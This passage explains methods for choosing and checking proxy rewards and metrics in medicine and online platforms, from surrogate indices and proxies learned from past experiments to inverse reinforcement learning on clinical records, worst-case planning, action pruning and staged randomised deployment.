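Economists have a similar problem with job-training programmes, whose full effect on employment takes years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets to estimate such effects early. One comes from an experiment and records who received the programme and their early outcomes. The other, a set of ordinary records, has the same early measurements and the late outcome, but not who received the programme.

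The surrogate index is the late outcome $Y$ that the ordinary records predict from the early measurements $S$ and a person's background $X$:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x, \text{records}]$$

The researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare treated with untreated people. To see why this can work, let $W=1$ mean that a person received the treatment. The average outcome if everyone in the experiment received it is

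$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] &= \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W=1, X]\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X, W=1] \mid W=1, X]\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X] \mid W=1, X]\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=1, X]\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds if treatment is unconfounded among people with the same background, as it is when researchers assign it at random. The second line only averages over the early measurements. The third line drops the treatment, which Prentice's criterion allows once we know the early measurements. The last line requires comparability, meaning that people with the same background and early measurements have the same expected outcome in both datasets.

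If the relationships are linear, the calculation is a weighted sum. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

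Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years in four places. They hid the late outcomes in Riverside and hid who had received training in the other three places. Employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters were enough to estimate an effect close to the nine-year result. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the late outcomes, because the index built from the early outcomes leaves out later changes unrelated to the programme.

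The same calculation gives the wrong answer in the earlier dose example. Survival was 85.3% among patients who reached the target blood pressure and 69.0% among the rest, and the high dose increased the share of patients who reached the target by 40 percentage points. The index predicts that the high dose raises survival by 6.5 percentage points compared with the low dose, but it actually lowers survival by 7.5 points. Target pressure does not meet Prentice's criterion.

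Neither dataset can show this failure, because one lacks the late outcome and the other lacks the treatment. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a medical counterpart, which uses multiple trials to test how well treatment effects on an index track effects on the clinical outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a surrogate index for data with unobserved confounding.

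A policy can also use a surrogate index as its reward. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, effects estimated from an index were indistinguishable from effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

### Why effects are better evidence than people

Online platforms run thousands of experiments a year, so they can check what happened to the long-term outcome when earlier changes moved a proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants broadly agreed that, when a company has enough experiments, proxies learned from them are preferable to proxies learned from ordinary records.

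The correlation between individuals' viewing time and their later activity is confounded by free time. People who watch many videos this week are more likely to be active in six months, partly because they have more free time. Autoplay raises viewing time without giving anyone more free time, so this correlation is weak evidence of autoplay's long-term effect. In a randomised test, both groups have about the same amount of free time. If, across many tests, changes that raised viewing time more also raised later activity more, that is evidence about what happens when a platform acts on viewing time.

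The two kinds of evidence conflicted in the arrhythmia trial. Patients whose irregular heartbeats were easily suppressed had a lower risk, but the drugs that suppressed those heartbeats increased deaths. Sigerson and colleagues cite a similar problem at the music service Pandora. In a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements, standard methods for analysing ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

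Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, turn this idea into a formula. Let $\Delta^N$ be a change's true effect on the long-term outcome, $\Delta^P$ its true effect on the proxy and $\hat\Delta^P$ the effect on the proxy that a test measures. The quality of the proxy is

$$\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \hat\Delta^P) = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi / \text{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

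$\Xi$ is the variance of the random error in the measured effect, which shrinks as the test gets larger. $\text{Var}(\Delta^P)$ is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from one test to another. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test, as in this invented comparison:

| Proxy | Correlation of true effects | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
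| Viewing time | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

In the small test, the random error is 8 times the variance of the true effects for return visits, but 0.44 times for viewing time. Return visits follow the long-term outcome more closely than viewing time does, but they are too noisy to be useful until the test is large.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also choose weights for combining several proxies, giving less weight to those that largely repeat each other. They applied the method to 307 tests from an industrial recommender and report that the resulting proxies compared well with several alternatives.

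Correlations between measured effects can still be spurious. If chance puts slightly more of the enthusiastic users in the treated group, both the proxy and the long-term outcome will look better there even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that placebo tests, in which nobody's service changes, can show strong relationships between metrics for this reason. One solution is to split each test randomly into halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The two halves have the same true effects but independent errors.

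### When the past experiments stop applying

Short tests usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. It is often hard to find a better proxy than the short-run value of the long-term metric itself.

Those results come from the kinds of change that companies have already tried. The formula for proxy quality assumes that each new test is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Workshop participants warned that a proxy learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking.

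They also described how a team could make a proxy that had worked well fail. Suppose that in past tests, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. The team starts sending a notification every 7 days, which raises activity on day 7 but gives people no lasting reason to return. An algorithm that searches thousands of policies for the highest predicted score could easily find policies like this one. It would be extrapolating from one kind of change to another, even if every user behaved in ways seen before.

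The record of past tests is also incomplete. Companies usually end tests that are going badly, so they have less evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop over time. Learning a proxy entirely from experiments requires at least as many long tests as the proxy has components, and many companies have too few.

### Learning how much each signal should count

Companies often set the weights in a recommender's score by hand. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) learns the weights from data instead. It treats a set of weights as an action and a long-term target, such as keeping users, as the reward.

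Researchers studied a short-video platform that combined nine signals. They randomly varied the signals' weights across 4.5 million users and recorded three weeks of behaviour, then used importance weighting to estimate how other weights would have performed. The learner chose weights whose estimated performance had a high lower confidence limit. This limit was set further below the estimate when the estimate depended on few users. Because the weights varied at random, users' hidden characteristics could not confound the comparison.

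The number of users who stayed was too noisy to be a practical reward. The confidence interval for its improvement included increases of up to 300%, which no change in ranking could plausibly cause. Jeunen and colleagues therefore used a "learnt reward", a metric they had fitted to past A/B tests to agree with the long-term target and detect differences more reliably. They then ran two-week tests of the new weights on two platforms. The table gives 95% intervals for the percentage change.

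| Metric | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04 to +0.27 | +0.03 to +0.51 |
| Retention | −0.05 to +0.07 | +0.01 to +0.25 |
| Time on platform | −0.07 to +0.34 | +0.08 to +1.14 |

The learnt reward, a proxy for retention, rose on both platforms, but retention clearly rose only on platform B. Retention here meant using the app again the next day, so even platform B's result doesn't establish a long-term benefit.

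Long-term retention is still a proxy for what is good for users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive viewing, a platform that learned its weights from retention would detect the harm only after users had lost most of the benefit of visiting.

The method also works only near the weights that the platform tried. If the platform draws random weights from a fixed range, the usual estimate can rise simply because the learner moves towards or beyond the edge of that range, where there is little data. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing the weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the current ones, which has no hard edge and gives more data on small changes.

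### Rewards inferred from what clinicians do

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed decisions. A doctor may consider dozens of facts that nobody could put into a formula, and the hope is that her choices reveal how she weighs them.

In the common maximum-entropy version, people are more likely to act in ways that earn more reward, but they don't always choose the best action. If $\tau$ is a patient's whole course of treatment and $r_\psi$ the reward to be learned, then

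$$P(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $p(\tau)$ reflects how patients respond to treatment. Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, apply this to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using intensive-care records. Their program raises the reward for treatments that appear in the records and lowers it for treatments that its own current policy would produce. It also updates the policy as the reward changes. To try out treatments, it uses a model of patients that it learned from the same records, with a penalty for situations the records cover poorly.

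They report that the learned policy did better on aPTT, a blood-clotting test that doctors use to monitor heparin. The method was meant to avoid relying on single measurements like this one, and a better aPTT result doesn't show whether patients would have fewer clots or bleeds.

For a single decision, the formula calculates rewards from how often doctors choose each treatment. If they give one treatment four times as often as another to similar patients, the first gets a reward that is higher by $\ln 4 = 1.39$. In the dose log, where 800 patients received the low dose and 200 the high dose, this correctly favours the low dose. But in the earlier log of a harmful treatment, doctors treated 480 of 600 mildly ill patients. For these patients, treatment therefore gets a reward 1.39 higher than no treatment, even though treatment lowers their survival from 95% to 90%.

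Suppose the log records severity, so confounding is no longer a problem. The learner would treat every mildly ill patient and no severely ill one, and 78.0% of all patients would survive. That is slightly worse than the doctors' 78.2%, and 81% would survive if nobody were treated. The learner would exaggerate the doctors' harmful habit because it counts their most common choice as the best one.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* notes that this assumption often fails in medicine, where expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary. Decisions also don't determine a unique reward. For example, adding potential-based shaping to a reward doesn't change which decisions are optimal.

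### Preferences drawn from discharge summaries

The same work infers rewards from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies, which cover the illness, the treatment and the result. A language model scores each stay from 1 to 5 based on its summary. The two lowest scores are for patients who died, and the other three range from survival with severe lasting problems to a good recovery. The model also rates how much information the summary contains about sepsis treatment.

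A second program compares pairs of patients and learns a reward for each step of treatment. If $R(\tau)$ is the sum of these rewards over a stay, the probability that stay $i$ is better than stay $j$ is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

A stay with a total of 3 has an 88% chance of being preferred to one with a total of 1. Training gives more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely and whose summaries both discuss sepsis treatment in detail.

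The data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model's scores matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's (0.910 and 0.917 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how closely different rewards, summed over a stay, tracked patient outcomes. Organ support means vasopressors, ventilation or dialysis.

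| Reward | Days alive without organ support | Death in hospital | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| From summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| From shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The reward from summaries correlated more strongly with recovery than the survival reward did, but slightly less strongly with death. The recovery correlation is partly built in, because the summaries given to the language model included the patient's discharge destination. The table also covers only patients treated by their doctors, so optimising the reward could still produce a poor policy, as with medR.

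The policy trained on this reward was about as closely associated with survival as policies trained on survival itself. Patients whose doctors departed from the policy received more drugs, which the study presents as a sign that the policy achieves good results with less treatment. But doctors who depart from a policy that recommends low doses will mostly have given higher ones, whether or not the lower doses are better. The main patterns also appeared in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, where the same explanation could apply.

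Errors in the records can enter the reward. The doctor who writes the summary often shares the habits of the doctors who gave the treatment, so the summary may present an overused drug as good care. The language model's agreement with clinicians shows that it reads summaries as they do, but the summaries may still misjudge the treatment. The scoring rules also build in judgements about outcomes. A sudden death scores 1 and a prolonged, expected death scores 2, so a learner could gain reward by making dying take longer.

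Confounding can also bias the learned reward, because that reward depends on the dose. If sicker patients receive more drugs and have worse summaries, the program may learn that the drugs are bad. The learned reward did penalise higher doses in patients with low organ-failure scores, which could reflect sound medicine or confounding. A better estimate of the drugs' effects would not correct such confounding, because the mistake would be in the reward.

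### Treating the written reward as a clue

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the designers' reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that they chose a proxy that works well in the situations they had in mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a possible true reward $r_*$, given the written reward $\tilde r$, is

$$P(r_* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r_*)\,P(r_*)$$

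where $P(\tilde r \mid r_*)$ is higher when optimising $\tilde r$ in those familiar situations gives good results by $r_*$. Suppose the designers had only ordinary doses in mind when they decided to reward blood pressure. At those doses, "raise blood pressure" and "raise blood pressure without cutting off blood to the gut" may lead to the same choices, so both remain plausible. They disagree about a triple dose, and the learner should then treat its value as uncertain.

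A cautious learner can choose the policy whose worst result is best across a set $\mathcal{R}$ of plausible rewards. If $\pi_0$ is current practice, it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_0)\big]$$

In the dose log, one plausible reward might be the percentage of patients who reach the target pressure. Another might subtract 50 points for every high dose to allow for unseen harm. The gains over current practice are:

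| Policy | Pressure only | Pressure minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose for everyone | −8 | +2 |
| High dose for everyone | +32 | −8 |
| Current practice | 0 | 0 |

Any shift towards one dose lowers the score on one of the rewards, so the learner keeps the current mixture. It avoids the harmful high dose but misses the small gain in survival from giving everyone the low dose. The learner also has to subtract the score for current practice, because otherwise adding a constant to one reward could change the chosen policy without changing how that reward ranks policies.

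The early-stopping rule described above is also a worst-case method, since it guards against every reward within a chosen angle of the proxy. Worst-case methods fail if the true reward is outside the set of rewards they consider. If the log contains nothing about blood flow to the gut, designers may not think to include rewards that penalize harm to it. A very broad set gives more protection but leaves fewer policies that improve on current practice under every reward in the set.

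### Using noisy signals only to rule actions out

*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) uses early measurements (changes in SOFA and lactate) only to remove unpromising treatments. Its method then learns to choose among the remaining treatments from 90-day survival alone.

At the pruning stage, the program learns a separate action value for survival and for each early signal, because nobody knows how the signals should be weighted. For each patient state, it draws many random sets of weights and uses each set to pick one of 25 treatments at random, favouring those with high combined values. Any treatment picked at least once remains available. With 75 draws, a treatment with a 5% chance of being picked in each draw has a 98% chance of remaining, while one with a 0.1% chance per draw has a 7% chance.

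In a sepsis simulator, raising the weight of the early signals from 0.1 to 1 reduced ordinary Q-learning's score from 2 to −8, which was worse than learning from the final outcome alone. The pruning method's scores stayed stable. The evidence for the method is fairly strong because the researchers could run each policy in the simulator and observe the result.

The evidence from real patients is weaker. Shirali and colleagues used records of 20,912 intensive-care stays and estimated values by weighted importance sampling. Survival was worth 100 and death −100. The doctors scored 51.9 on this scale. The figures after ± are standard errors from ten training runs.

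| Policy | Estimated value | Same treatment as doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Best conservative Q-learning | 35 ± 21 | 18.6% |
| Best discrete BCQ (stays close to doctors) | 51 ± 22 | 42.8% |
| Strict pruning | 66 ± 19 | 22.1% |

Strict pruning has the highest estimate, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it is better. The comparison also has the usual problems of off-policy evaluation, including hidden confounders.

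Pruning can remove good treatments as well as bad ones. At a moderate setting, an average of 11.6 of the 25 treatments remained, and they included the doctor's choice 83% of the time. At the strict setting, an average of 4.1 remained, and they included it 49% of the time. The method assumes that the best treatment looks reasonable under at least one weighting of the signals. If strict pruning in the dose log relied mainly on blood pressure, it could remove the low dose, and later training on survival could not restore it.

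### Leaving the choice to a clinician

Some policies recommend a set of good actions instead of one. Shirali and colleagues mention such set-valued policies, including work by Tang, Modi and colleagues in which a clinician makes the final choice. With positive values, a simple set contains every action that comes within a fraction $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\Pi(s) = \{a : Q(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\}$$

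Offering a set of actions lets the clinician use information that the log leaves out, such as a patient's wishes. It assumes that the set contains a good action and that the clinician can recognise it. In the dose log, a learner rewarded for survival with $\zeta = 10\%$ would offer both doses, because the high dose's survival rate of 72.5% is above the cut-off of 72%. A learner rewarded for reaching target pressure would offer only the high dose, so the clinician would have no better option to choose.

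Small losses can also add up. If a clinician gives up 5% of the value at each of 14 decisions, less than half of it remains. Designers can guard against this by assuming, when they calculate values, that the clinician will later choose the worst action on each list.

Doctors' enrolment decisions in the care-management programme showed that human choice does not reliably correct a bad proxy. A set-valued policy might do better if clinicians know what the reward leaves out, but a trial would need to test this.

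A policy can also abstain, leaving a decision to the clinician when it has too little data or when plausible rewards favor different actions. Only four patients received the triple dose, so the policy should make no recommendation about it. A platform could decline to use a proxy when a new test's effect is much larger than any effect in its long-term experiments. Abstention works only if the learner can detect when it is unreliable. Like pessimism, it would not stop a learner whose reward is based on blood pressure from recommending the high dose, for which there is ample data.

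### Releasing a policy in stages

Once a policy has passed the checks on old records and in silent running, a hospital or platform can try it on a small number of patients or users before using it more widely. If a random group stays on the old policy and the true goal is measured in both groups, comparing them can expose a wrong reward, confounding or a bad extrapolation.

Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. Although Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals were rare, they list several that would have misled a short trial:

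| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent than control after a year |
| Facebook weakened quality signals in its ranking for some users | About 0.4% more items viewed after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than control after three months |

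All three changes involved quality or relevance, areas where participants thought reversals were more common. The longer trials still measured engagement, so they corrected a short-term proxy but did not directly measure whether people were better off.

Small stages limit harm but also make it harder to detect. In the dose example, a stage with 50 patients in each group would have, on average, about 11 deaths under current practice and 14 under the high dose, which could easily be due to chance. The larger trial calculated earlier, with 800 in each group, would cause about 48 extra deaths if nobody checked the results before the end. The hospital therefore needs to combine results across stages and decide in advance when to stop.

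Long experiments are also complicated because a recommender keeps learning from new data, so the policy at the end of a year may differ from the one at the start. A short stage may miss people who rarely use the service. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for checking whether a proxy works.

### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Wrong reward | Confounding | Extrapolation |
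|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index from ordinary records | Helps if the early measurements capture the whole effect | Randomisation protects the early effects, but not the link to the late outcome | Little help with new kinds of treatment |
| Proxy chosen from past experiments | Helps if the long-term metric is close to the true goal | Strong protection, after correcting for shared random error | Fails for new kinds of change |
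| Learned signal weights | Helps as far as the target is right | Strong protection when the weights vary at random | Reliable only near the weights tried |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Helps if people usually choose well | Can turn habits and hidden reasons into rewards | Needs a separate safeguard |
| Preferences from clinical notes | Captures more than survival, but includes doctors' and the scorer's biases | Can make a drug look bad because sicker patients receive it | Needs a separate safeguard |
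| Inverse reward design and worst-case planning | Helps if the true reward is among the candidates | No direct help | Helps with rewards in new situations, but not with predicting what actions do |
| Action pruning | Limits the influence of noisy signals | No direct help | Can remove poorly supported actions |
| Set-valued policy | Helps if the set includes a good action and the clinician picks it | Clinician may know what the log omits | Clinician can reject an unfamiliar action |
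| Abstention | Helps only where plausible rewards disagree | Helps only if the learner allows for hidden factors | Direct help where data are scarce |
| Staged, randomised deployment | Detects it if the trial measures the true goal for long enough | Detects its effect on outcomes | Detects failures in the situations tested |
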